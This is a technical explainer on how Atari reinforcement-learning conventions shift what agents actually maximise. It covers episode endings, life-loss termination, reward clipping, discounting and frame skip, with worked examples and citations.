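# Episode endings, random starts, sticky actions and frame skipping in Atari reinforcement learning, and how they change what agents learn to pursue

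## How an Atari game becomes a reward-maximisation task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that produce a numerical reward. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested many reinforcement learning methods on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They usually use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that runs a game, passes the screen to the agent, takes the agent's joystick commands and returns each change in the score as reward.

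The score is the only goal that researchers state, but before learning starts they must also decide when an episode (one stretch of play, starting from a reset) ends, how much randomness to add to the game and how often the agent may act. Several of these decisions change the quantity that the agent maximises.

### From cartridge to reward

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented ALE as a test of general competence, in which one agent design has to cope with dozens of games without being tailored to any of them. ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console. The console has 128 bytes of memory and draws 60 screen images, or frames, a second, each 160 by 210 pixels. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus a button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions, including doing nothing.

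Stella only runs the game. ALE adds a layer that works out the current score and whether the game has ended. Whoever adds a new game to ALE writes its reward and termination functions. The reward is typically the change in score from one time step to the next. An episode begins on the first frame after a reset and stops when the game ends, usually when the player loses their last life. The emulator then does not advance until the next reset, according to *Environment Specifications* by the Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE.

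Very little of this reaches the agent. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The network received the screen images, the rewards, a signal that the episode had ended and the list of available actions. It had no access to the game's rules or the console's memory. A researcher who redefines the end signal therefore changes one of only four inputs the network learns from.

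### Return and value

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of each action. To compare policies, a learning algorithm needs a single number for a whole stretch of play. Mnih and colleagues use the discounted return:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at decision step $t'$, and $T$ is the step at which the game terminates. The agent chooses one action at each decision step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by $\gamma$ once for each decision step of delay.

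Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the next three steps bring 1, 0 and 5 points, and then the game ends. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, although the score rises by 6.

The value of a state under a given policy is the agent's average return from that state, taken over any randomness in the game and the policy. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest value, and which policy that is depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Castro (2025) therefore concludes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that if one algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is not clear which of the resulting best policies is better.

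### Where the training objective and the score part ways

Papers report the game score per episode without discounting. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe this undiscounted sum as the primary measure of performance in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. It has differed from the training objective since Bellemare and colleagues' first benchmark, which trained agents for 5,000 episodes with $\gamma = 0.999$, then reported the average score over 500 further episodes. An episode could last 18,000 frames, or five minutes, and the agent acted on every fifth frame, so a full-length episode held 3,600 decisions. At the first decision, a point scored at the very end had a weight of about $0.999^{3600} \approx 0.027$ in the training objective, but it counted in full in the reported score.

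This has a practical justification. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally reach higher undiscounted scores when they train on the discounted sum, and that discounting discourages them from putting off scoring. On that view $\gamma$ is mostly an aid to learning, but it is still part of what the algorithm maximises.

Reward clipping also makes the training reward differ from the game score. In *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained DQN on 49 games with the same learning settings. During training, they clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged, because the scale of scores varies enormously from game to game. They then evaluated the agents on the unmodified games.

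A made-up shooting game shows what the two operations do. The agent can either hit five small targets worth 10 points each, one per decision step starting now, or ignore them and go for a ship worth 100 points. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Plan | Game score | Discounted return | Discounted return with clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 10-point targets | 50 | 49.0 | 4.90 |
| 100-point ship, 20 steps away | 100 | 81.8 | 0.82 |
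| 100-point ship, 100 steps away | 100 | 36.6 | 0.37 |

Going for the ship always earns the higher game score. With discounting alone, it is still the better choice when the ship is 20 steps away, but not when it is 100 steps away. When rewards are also clipped, shooting small targets is better at both distances, because the algorithm counts scoring events and ignores their size. An agent that keeps shooting small targets under these settings is therefore correctly pursuing its training objective.

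The effect of reward clipping depends on the game. In Pong every point is worth the same, so clipping changes nothing. In a game that mixes small and large rewards, clipping can change which strategies score best. Castro remarks that an agent trained on clipped rewards cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even if very different events produced them. Machado and colleagues recount that some earlier benchmark agents instead divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they received, which rescales the rewards but keeps the ratios between them.

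The raw score is also an imperfect measure of success at the game. Machado and colleagues mention games in which an agent can maximise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while neglecting what a human player would consider the point. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the best policy in their comparison was to do nothing, because this avoids negative rewards. In Journey Escape, doing nothing scored 0, while the learning agents averaged between roughly −8,400 and −14,700. Bellemare and colleagues also observe that people often play without trying to maximise the score.

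### Four layers and nineteen options

Researchers set up an Atari task at four levels. The game runs in Stella at the lowest level, and ALE sits on top of it. The third level is a wrapper library, which converts ALE's inputs and outputs into a standard form. Common wrapper libraries are Gymnasium, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Dopamine. The agent's own code is the top level and defines the discount factor and the learning rule.

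Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* shows what happens to each action the agent picks. The wrapper sends the action to ALE four times, and each time ALE advances the game by one frame and returns the change in score as the reward. The wrapper adds up the four rewards and merges the last two screens by keeping the higher value of each pixel, because many Atari games draw some objects only on every other frame. It then checks whether the player has lost a life and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Finally, it replaces the summed reward with its sign, so two hits within the same four frames give the same reward as one.

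Castro's complaint is that papers define their algorithms for a clean mathematical object, the Markov decision process, and then run them on this stack without saying how the one maps onto the other. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over start states, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. It is tempting to equate the states with the screens and the transitions with Stella. But Castro lists ten options in ALE and another nine in the wrapper libraries, and most of them change some part of that object or what the agent can observe of it. Sorted by what they affect, they are:

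| What the option affects | Options and usual defaults |
|---|---|
| Version of the game | game mode, difficulty (both left at the game's own default) |
| What the agent observes | image or memory contents (colour image), screen size (84 × 84), greyscale (on), extra greyscale axis (off), rescaled pixel values (off), merging of the last two frames (on), sound (off) |
| Actions | all 18 actions (off, so a smaller set per game), continuous joystick (off), threshold for the continuous joystick (0.5) |
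| Start states | do-nothing actions at reset (up to 30), automatic press of the fire button at reset (Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL) |
| Reward | clipping (see below) |
| Transitions | probability of repeating the previous action (0.25) |
| Time scale | frames per chosen action (4) |
| Episode end | maximum length (108,000 frames), end at each lost life (the libraries disagree) |

Sources disagree about whether Gymnasium clips rewards by default. Castro lists reward clipping as on by default in Gymnasium, Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3. This looks wrong for Gymnasium, at least in the current version, because the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* has no clipping argument. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* documents a newer interface for running many games in parallel, which clips rewards by default and sets the probability of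 a repeated action to 0. Users of that interface have to turn clipping off to reproduce Gymnasium's behaviour.

The name a programmer uses to load a game determines part of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two standard families of names. Names like ALE/Breakout-v5 give four frames per action and a 0.25 chance of repeating the previous action, while names like BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 give one frame per action and no random repeats. The Stable-Baselines3 wrapper is meant only for the second family. By default it repeats each action four times, so applying it to the first family would let the agent choose only once every sixteen frames.

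An expert who gets odd results will probably find such a slip, but a reader of the finished paper often can't detect it. Machado and colleagues complained that authors report frame skipping inconsistently.

### The conventions that matter most

Much of the table concerns image processing, but five conventions affect which possible futures the agent takes into account and how it weighs them.

The first is the rule for ending an episode. The episode can end only when the game does (game-over termination), or the training code can treat every lost life as an end even though the game continues (life-loss termination). The rule determines the end states, after which the learning algorithm counts all future reward as zero. A time cap, commonly 108,000 frames (half an hour), also stops play, regardless of the state of the game. This is called truncation.

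No-op starts change the start states by having the wrapper perform a random number of do-nothing actions, usually up to 30, before the agent takes control. Sticky actions change the transitions. The emulator is otherwise almost entirely predictable, but with sticky actions it repeats the previous action instead of the new one with a fixed probability, usually 0.25, so the same choice in the same state can have different results. Frame skip, the number of frames each chosen action lasts, sets the time scale and therefore how many seconds of play a given discount factor spans.

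None of the five settings changes the points a game awards for an event. If the score is the only stated goal, what do these settings add to it?

The training objective, the reported score and the learned goal are distinct. The training objective is the quantity that the algorithm maximises, including its discounting, clipping and end states. The reported score is the undiscounted total in the published table. The learned goal is whatever outcome a trained agent's choices favour across situations, and an observer can only infer it from behaviour. A setting may change one of these without changing another. For their 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues ended DQN's training episodes at each lost life but let evaluation episodes run for the whole game, which changed the training objective but not the definition of the reported score.

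## What ending an episode does to the value of an action

Although an end-of-episode signal does not affect the score, it changes the training objective because it determines whether the learning algorithm counts rewards after the current step. Programmers have often used the same signal for several different events.

### Terminal transitions, truncations and resets

A terminal transition, after which the algorithm counts no further reward, is only a mark on a stored piece of experience, and the game itself may carry on. A truncation, such as the half-hour cap, cuts off a game that could have continued. A reset puts the emulator back into a starting state. The three can occur together or separately:

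| What happens in the game | Terminal transition | Truncation | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player loses the last life | yes | no | yes |
| The half-hour cap runs out | no | yes | yes |
| The player loses a life, under life-loss termination | yes | no | no |
| The player loses a life, under game-over termination | no | no | no |

Older programming interfaces returned a single "done" flag after both a game over and a timeout, so a training program that read the flag as "terminal" treated every timeout as a game over. Kobayashi (2023) notes in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* that newer interfaces such as Gymnasium have started to separate the two. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues that if the time limit is only there to make training convenient, the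 algorithm should keep counting the reward that would have followed. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, the timeout is a true ending, and the agent needs to see how much time remains.

The opposite mistake is to miss an ending. If a program stores the last screen of one game and the first screen of the next as an ordinary step, the algorithm credits the fatal action with the value of a new game. Dying then appears to restart the game without penalty.

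### The Q-learning target

DQN is a version of Q-learning, a method that estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number stands for the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. The value of a state is then the Q of its best action, V(s) = max Q(s, a). Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, set out the learning rule, which one can write as

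$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where α is a step size between 0 and 1 and y is the target:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the step is terminal} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In practice this goes as follows.

1. The agent takes action a in state s. The program records the reward r, the next state s′ and a yes-or-no flag for "terminal".
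2. If the flag is "no", the program takes the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′, multiplies it by γ and adds r. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate helps to build another.
3. If the flag is "yes", the program skips the look ahead, and the target is r alone.
4. The program moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target.

Suppose an action's estimated value is 10, the reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the best estimate in the next state is 20. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, and the estimate rises to 11.08. If the agent sees the same screen and earns the same reward but the end-of-episode flag is set, the target is 1, and the estimate falls to 9.1.

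DQN computes the look-ahead with an older copy of its network, which keeps the targets steadier. It also stores each step in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. Each stored step includes the flag along with the state, action and reward, so a step that the wrapper marked gets the shortened target every time DQN samples it.

### An unwritten penalty

The two targets differ by exactly γ max Q(s′, a′), which is γV(s′). One can therefore rewrite the terminal target as

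$$r = \big[\,r - \gamma V(s')\,\big] + \gamma V(s')$$

The right-hand side is the target for an ordinary, unmarked step whose reward is lower by γV(s′). So marking a transition as terminal in a game that continues has the same effect on the agent's choices as leaving it unmarked and subtracting γV(s′) from its reward. When the game really has ended, no reward can follow, so V(s′) is zero and nothing is subtracted. In that case, the mark only removes the need to learn that V(s′) is zero.

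Here, V(s′) is the algorithm's value for continuing, which includes only the rewards up to the next marked event, if there is one.

A designer who writes a penalty into the reward chooses a fixed size for it. The implicit penalty depends on how much the agent expects to earn afterwards, which depends on the agent's policy. In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a coin worth 5 points hangs over a pit. The agent can jump for the coin and fall in, or walk past and get nothing. Either way the game continues, and from the next step the agent earns a steady ρ points per step. Earning ρ points per step has the value ρ/(1 − γ), here 10ρ. The last column gives the value of jumping when the programmer marks the fall as terminal.

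| Later income per step | V(s′) | Walk past | Jump, fall unmarked | Jump, fall marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (a beginner) | 4 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 1 (a skilled player) | 10 | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Without the mark, jumping is better by 5 points for both players. With the mark, the beginner should still jump, but the skilled player should walk past. The best action changes when income reaches about 0.56 points per step, where γV(s′) equals the 5 points for the coin. The coin, the pit and the rewards stay the same. The penalty grows from 3.6 to 9 only because the agent plays the rest of the game better.

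The mark therefore has little effect at the very start of training, when a network's estimates are near zero. With rewards clipped to at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.99 × 100 = 99.

Roderick and colleagues argue that because almost all Atari games give positive rewards, marking a lost life as the end of an episode in effect teaches the agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs". In general that is an overstatement, because a large enough reward can outweigh the loss, as the beginner in the table shows. But with clipped rewards a single step brings at most 1 point, so they are close to right for an agent that expects dozens of points from playing on.

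### Negative rewards turn the penalty into a bonus

Reversing the sign of every reward in the example makes the agent lose 5 points for taking the coin and turns the skilled player's income of 1 per step into a loss of 1 per step, so V(s′) = −10. Walking past is worth −9. Jumping is worth −14 if the fall is unmarked and −5 if it is marked. In the marked case, the agent should jump into the pit and lose 5 points, because the algorithm then stops counting a loss of 9.

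Ending the episode still subtracts γV(s′) from the target, but V(s′) is negative here, so the subtraction raises the target. Improvement also has the opposite effect, since an agent that learns to lose only 0.4 points per step does better to walk past, for −3.6. The agent may never discover this, though, because ending every episode at the first chance gives it little experience of what comes later.

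*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that episode endings can bias agents in either direction in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and the agent earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. One common reward formula is always positive, and another is always negative. Because the algorithm implicitly assigns zero reward after an ending, agents trained with the positive formula could collect more reward by looping near the expert's path without finishing the task, while the negative formula pushes agents to end the episode early. A third formula allows both signs, but early in training the classifier easily identifies the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent commonly learns to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

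In their most telling check, they froze the classifier so that its output was the same for every input, which made the reward a positive constant at each step. They then trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The agent reached an episode reward of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It learned a fair amount of hopping without any demonstrations, because falling ended the episode and cut off the constant reward.

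An algorithm can therefore score well because the ending rule happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate, includes two designed to reveal this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

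In most Atari games, continuing to play has positive value, but there are exceptions. Roderick and colleagues point to Pong, where the agent receives −1 whenever the opponent scores. Continuing has negative value for an agent that loses most rallies, as it did for early learners in Journey Escape that did worse than doing nothing. Marking a state in the middle of the game as terminal raises the value of actions that lead such an agent there, because it replaces the negative future value with zero.

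### What a constant added to every reward does

If the sign matters, so must the zero point. Add a constant c to every reward, and an episode of T steps gains

$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant c to every reward changes every policy's discounted return by the same amount if all episodes have the same length or none ever ends, so the policies keep their ranking. If the agent's choices affect episode length, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the return rises by 9.6 for an episode of 10 steps and by 63.4 for one of 100 steps.

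Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, make the same argument without discounting, where the gain is c × T. In their grid-world example, each step on the way to a goal gives a reward of −1. If that reward is shifted to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

Kobayashi tested such shifts on a simulated task in which the agent balances a double pendulum on a cart. The original rewards are positive and at most 10 per step, and in one condition he subtracted 10 from each, making them all negative. He trained 12 agents per setting for 2,000 episodes each, using two algorithms that both assign zero value after an ending, and took each agent's median return over 100 test episodes. In the MuJoCo simulator, the average of these medians fell from about 5,500 to 36 with one algorithm and from about 8,660 to 36 with the other. In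 a second simulator, the averages fell from around 8,340 and 7,460 to about 140.

Kobayashi describes this as a failure to learn the optimal policy, which he says the shift leaves unchanged in theory. That contradicts Knox and colleagues, who are right about this task. Kobayashi cites a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which lets a designer add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is some function of the state, without changing which policies are best. Over an episode of T steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, leaving γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). A constant c fits this form if Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that in tasks with endings, the term left at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by setting Φ to zero in terminal states. With a constant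 Φ, the term left at the end is −γ^T c/(1 − γ), which depends on T, and the agent controls T by falling or not falling.

Kobayashi's own figures suggest that the failed agents were doing what the shifted rewards asked for. The best agents in MuJoCo scored about 9,358, or roughly 9.4 points per step if one assumes the simulator's usual limit of 1,000 steps. After the subtraction, that is a loss of about 0.6 per step, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted total is near −64. An agent that scores 36 at no more than 10 points per step has fallen after about four steps, at a total loss of about 4. By the shifted objective, falling at once is much better than balancing well. (This is a rough calculation, since the discount factor in the experiment may have differed, but the ranking holds for any γ above roughly 0.85.)

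He also saw the effect on a physical robot made of five linked actuators, which hung from a bar and had to learn to swing with all its joints in step. The reward was always negative, and the episode ended in failure when a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after the ending was set to zero, the agents learned to fail as fast as possible. There were only three training runs per method, but the result matches the derivation.

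The zero point is a particular worry when a program infers the reward from people's choices between pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues show that a constant added to every reward cancels out when two clips of equal length are compared by their summed rewards. The choices therefore contain no information about the constant, so whether the agent gains by ending an episode is arbitrary. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests including in the training data steps from the end state to itself, each with reward 0, to fix the zero point. A designer can also choose the sign of the rewards deliberately. For a landing task, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) forces all learned rewards to be negative so that the agent finishes quickly, because an ending there generally means success.

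### Death as a state of reward zero

The most general version of this argument comes from the theory of idealised agents. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and AIμ, a simpler variant that knows its environment from the start. At each time step the agent acts and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward.

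In this theory, the probabilities that an environment assigns to the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

$$L(\text{history}, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid \text{history}, a)$$

Here ν is the environment and e runs over the possible percepts. Dying means no percept arrives, and since the agent chooses its actions in response to percepts, it never acts again.

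They then build a second environment, identical to the first except that the missing probability leads to a death state. The agent can never leave this state and always receives reward 0 there. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments, because value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities and the death state adds only zeros to that sum. An agent of this kind therefore behaves as if death had reward zero, even if no one specified that reward.

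Whether AIμ avoids death depends on the sign of the other rewards. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has value 0. If no reward is negative, AIμ will avoid that action whenever another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, every way of surviving is worth less than 0, so AIμ will take a fatal action whenever one is available. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. The choice of range no longer matters if the designer explicitly includes the death state in the model and shifts its reward along with all the others.

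The theorems about avoiding and seeking death assume bounded rewards, an agent that knows its environment and maximises value perfectly, and a death that is certain and immediate. Martin and colleagues warn that their agents are incomputable and that the agents people build may behave differently.

### From ideal agents to learning ones

The equivalence still holds because it follows from how rewards are counted. Pardo and colleagues describe the usual convention in reinforcement learning in the same terms, with an ending treated as entry into a state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward. DQN's terminal target builds that convention into the learning rule. The effect of an ending also still depends on the sign of the rewards, as the pendulum shows.

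The split between avoiding and seeking death holds only partly in Q-learning. In the theory, a fatal action brings no percept and therefore no reward, so it is worth exactly 0. In Q-learning, the terminal step still gives the reward r, which is why the beginner in the coin example should jump even though no reward in the game is negative. The effect is also smaller when an action only risks a marked ending. If the ending has probability p and the action otherwise leads to a state of the same value, the mark lowers the action's value by pγV(s′) on average. With a 10% risk, V(s′) = 10 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.9 points, which a modest reward can outweigh.

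Atari agents also differ from AIXI in their experience of death. AIXI has only one life, and as long as it survives, its estimate of the danger along its actual path tends to zero, even if the danger is real. An Atari agent goes through thousands of endings, and the training program keeps them in memory, so there is plenty of data on which actions lead to them.

It has no exact value for anything else. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the true values only if it keeps a separate entry for each state and action, tries each of them infinitely often and shrinks its step size towards zero. Training a neural network on Atari meets none of these conditions. The penalty that shapes its behaviour is γ times an estimate, so any error in the estimate also makes the penalty wrong.

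Errors in the value estimates are less likely to change which action an agent chooses when the gap between actions is large. Roderick and colleagues compared their best DQN network with a poor one at two moments in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. When the ball was far away, both networks gave all actions nearly the same value, and they chose different ones. When only a move to the left could save the ball, and dropping it was a terminal transition, the estimates were much further apart. Two moments are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. Marking a transition as terminal removes γV(s′) from one action's value and leaves it in the others, which creates a large gap in a single step, while the benefit of aiming the ball well arrives much later and is easily lost in the noise.

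Removing the terminal mark from every ending doesn't solve the problem. In one of Kobayashi's conditions, the algorithm bootstrapped through every ending, including real failures. Play never continues after a fall, so no later experience corrects the estimated value of the state that follows it. One of his two algorithms still performed reasonably well on the pendulum under this rule. The other averaged about 1,030 in MuJoCo with the original positive rewards, compared with 5,500 when it assigned a value of zero after the end.

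## Treating a lost life as the end of an episode

Most Atari games give the player several lives. A player loses one in Breakout by missing the ball and in Seaquest by running into a shark. Life-loss termination marks every lost life as terminal, while game-over termination marks only the last one.

### A convention that arrived with DQN

In ALE's first benchmark, published in 2013, an episode ended only when the game did. Machado and colleagues note that this rule often makes it hard for agents to learn that a lost life matters. Mnih and colleagues introduced life-loss termination with their 2015 version of DQN, but used it only during training. In their 2018 paper introducing the *Dopamine* software library, Castro, Moitra and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that adds artificial episode boundaries to the agent's memory.

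Later researchers often adopted DQN's settings along with its algorithm. According to Castro and colleagues, the published versions of C51, Rainbow and IQN, three successors to DQN, all ended episodes when the agent lost a life. Machado and colleagues found that ending episodes at a lost life and ending them only at game over were both common, while *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports that most authors ended training episodes at a lost life.

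In the 2018 journal version of their article, Machado and colleagues recommended using only the game-over signal. They argued that agents should receive as little game-specific information as possible, and they doubted that the lives signal was much use. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeats the argument about game-specific knowledge and supports the recommendation.

### How a wrapper marks a death

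Life-loss termination takes only a few lines of code. In *env.py*, a 95-line Atari wrapper on GitHub, a death during training goes as follows.

1. After the four frames of an action, the wrapper reads the number of remaining lives from ALE and compares it with the number it stored after the previous step.
2. If the number has dropped but is still above zero, the wrapper reports that the episode is over. It also sets an internal flag, which records that only a life has gone.
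3. The training program reacts as it would to any ending. It stores the step as terminal and calls the wrapper's reset function.
4. The reset function checks the flag, clears it and sends a single do-nothing action to the game, which is still running. The agent's next "episode" starts from there.

After a real game over, the flag is off, and the reset function restarts the game, blanks the stack of recent screens that the network takes as input, and plays a random number of do-nothing actions. After a death that is only marked as the end of an episode, the function skips these steps, so the first input of the new "episode" still contains screens from before the death.

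The wrapper never marks a drop to zero lives as the end of an episode, relying instead on the game's own game-over signal. A comment in the code gives Q*bert as the reason. The programmer can turn off the life-loss check entirely for evaluation, and forgetting to do so can distort the reported score. If a game has three lives and each earns the same number of points, a program that records a score at every reported ending will record a third of the true score.

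The phrase "terminal on loss of life" can refer to two different mechanisms, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024), which presents a fast successor to Rainbow, uses it for restarting the game at every death. That would be a very different task, because the agent would see only as much of the game as it could reach on one life. The paper uses "life information" for putting a terminal mark in the memory while the game continues. Yet the option that does this in Dopamine is called `terminal_on_life_loss`, and Castro and colleagues describe it as a boundary in the memory.

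### What a death costs under each rule

An invented game has three identical lives. Each life lasts 500 decision steps, about 33 seconds of play, and every step brings the same reward r. Nothing that happens in one life affects the next, and a new life starts immediately after a death. The discount factor is γ = 0.99, and the agent dies at the start of its first life.

Under life-loss termination, the algorithm counts only the current life, so the agent loses the value of 500 steps:

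$$r\,\frac{1-0.99^{500}}{1-0.99} \approx 99.3\,r$$

Under game-over termination, an agent that survives has 1,500 steps ahead of it, and one that dies has 1,000. The difference in value is

$$r\,\frac{1-0.99^{1500}}{1-0.99} - r\,\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99} = r\,\frac{0.99^{1000}-0.99^{1500}}{1-0.99} \approx 0.004\,r$$

The loss is tiny because the next life begins immediately and earns just as much reward. The agent will miss the last 500 steps of the game, but those are at least 1,000 steps away, so rewards there have a weight of 0.00004 or less.

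| Cost of dying at the start of a life | First life | Second life | Last life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-loss termination, γ = 0.99 | 99.3r | 99.3r | 99.3r |
| Game-over termination, γ = 0.99 | 0.004r | 0.65r | 99.3r |
| Either rule, γ = 1 | 500r | 500r | 500r |

The general formula covers deaths later in a life too. If the current life has n steps left and the agent has k further lives of L steps each, then

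$$\text{cost under life loss} = r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{cost under game over} = \gamma^{kL} \times r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

The two rules assign the same loss to a death on the last life. On earlier lives they do so only without discounting, when the factor γ^{kL} equals 1.

The relative gap narrows as γ approaches 1. Clark and colleagues use γ = 0.997, because lower discount factors can make even a perfectly trained agent miss the highest score. At that setting, dying at the start of the first life reduces the return by 259r under life-loss termination and by about 13r under game-over termination. At γ = 0.999, the value used in *Observe and Look Further*, the reductions are 394r and 145r. Both groups trained their agents without life-loss termination.

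The two rules also treat extra lives differently, even without discounting. Suppose the agent can earn a fourth life that lasts 500 steps. Under game-over termination with γ = 1, this adds 500r to both the final score and the training objective. Under life-loss termination, it still adds 500r to the final score but nothing to the training objective for any γ, because the algorithm stops counting rewards at the next death, so the agent has no reason to collect an extra life unless the game also awards points for it.

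The agreement at γ = 1 also fails if progress carries over from one life to the next. Suppose the agent has 80 steps left in its first life, whatever it does, and two more lives of 500 steps each. It can keep earning r per step, or spend the next 50 steps fetching a key. It earns nothing during those 50 steps, but the key doubles its reward per step for the rest of the game.

| Without discounting | Rest of this life | Rest of the game |
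|---|---|---|
| Ignore the key | 80r | 1,080r |
| Fetch the key | 60r | 2,060r |

The agent should ignore the key under life-loss termination, where only the first column of figures counts, and fetch it under game-over termination. The best choices are the same with γ = 0.99. Under life-loss termination, ignoring the key yields 55r and fetching it yields 31r. Under game-over termination, ignoring it yields 100r and fetching it yields 121r.

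### The case for marking deaths

Supporters of life-loss termination reason that death is bad, that the ordinary training signal barely registers it, and that marking it makes learning faster.

Roderick and colleagues argue that many human players know a lost life is bad the first time they play, and that it is hard to imagine a situation in which the best policy would lose one. Such situations exist, as the next section describes, but in most games losing a life lowers the final score.

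In the three-lives game, a death lowers the score by 500r, so an agent that maximised the score would give up a life only for a bonus of more than 500r. With γ = 0.99, an agent at the start of its first life would give up that life for any bonus above 99.3r under life-loss termination, or above 0.004r under game-over termination. If the game offers a 10r bonus that requires losing that life, the agent trained with game-over termination takes it and ends with a lower score than the agent trained with life-loss termination, which refuses it.

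The best argument for the convention is probably that discounting makes spare lives almost worthless to the agent, and treating a lost life as the end of an episode restores a substantial incentive to keep them. But this changes what the agent maximises, whereas people usually defend the convention by saying that it helps the agent learn.

The ordinary signal is very weak in this example, because losing the first life lowers a value of about 100r by only 0.004r, far less than the errors in a neural network's estimates. The signal can be much stronger in real games. Suppose the game pauses for two seconds after each death, so the agent earns nothing for 30 decision steps. With γ = 0.99, the delay alone lowers the value by 26r, about 6,000 times the effect of losing the life itself. An agent may therefore learn to avoid death even when episodes end only at game over, but mainly because of the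 wait.

Treating each death as terminal should speed up learning because a terminal target contains no estimate, so it is exact for the modified objective from the first time the agent dies. Under game-over termination, only the last death of each game provides such a target, because the targets for earlier deaths include the network's estimate of future reward in the next life. In Montezuma's Revenge, which gives the player five lives, life-loss termination provides up to five exact targets per game instead of one.

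*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), a study of agents that explore in groups, ends episodes at game over in its main experiments, but acknowledges that ending them when a life is lost may help an agent quickly learn what death means.

### What the life counter gives away

Machado and colleagues object that the lives signal is game-specific information. To use the signal, Roderick and colleagues had to modify their ALE interface, which did not provide the number of lives.

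People also write ALE's reward and game-over functions separately for each game, and most libraries restrict the agent to the joystick positions that have a distinct effect in that game, as Castro points out. However, marking deaths can change which way of playing is best, as the examples of the key and the extra life show, while leaving out redundant joystick positions does not.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) warns that an end-of-episode signal often leaks information about the true reward. An agent that receives +1 for every step it is alive and 0 when it dies can reach a high score in Breakout without access to the real score, because it breaks more bricks the longer it survives. The researchers wanted to show what agents learn from curiosity alone, so they removed the signal.

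*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar precaution. Its agents learned a reward function from people's choices between short clips, and the researchers withheld both life-loss and end-of-episode signals in Atari games. But when they used a program in place of the human judges, they replaced each episode end with a penalty in every game except Pong. The agents still received some information about endings, but they had to learn it from the feedback.

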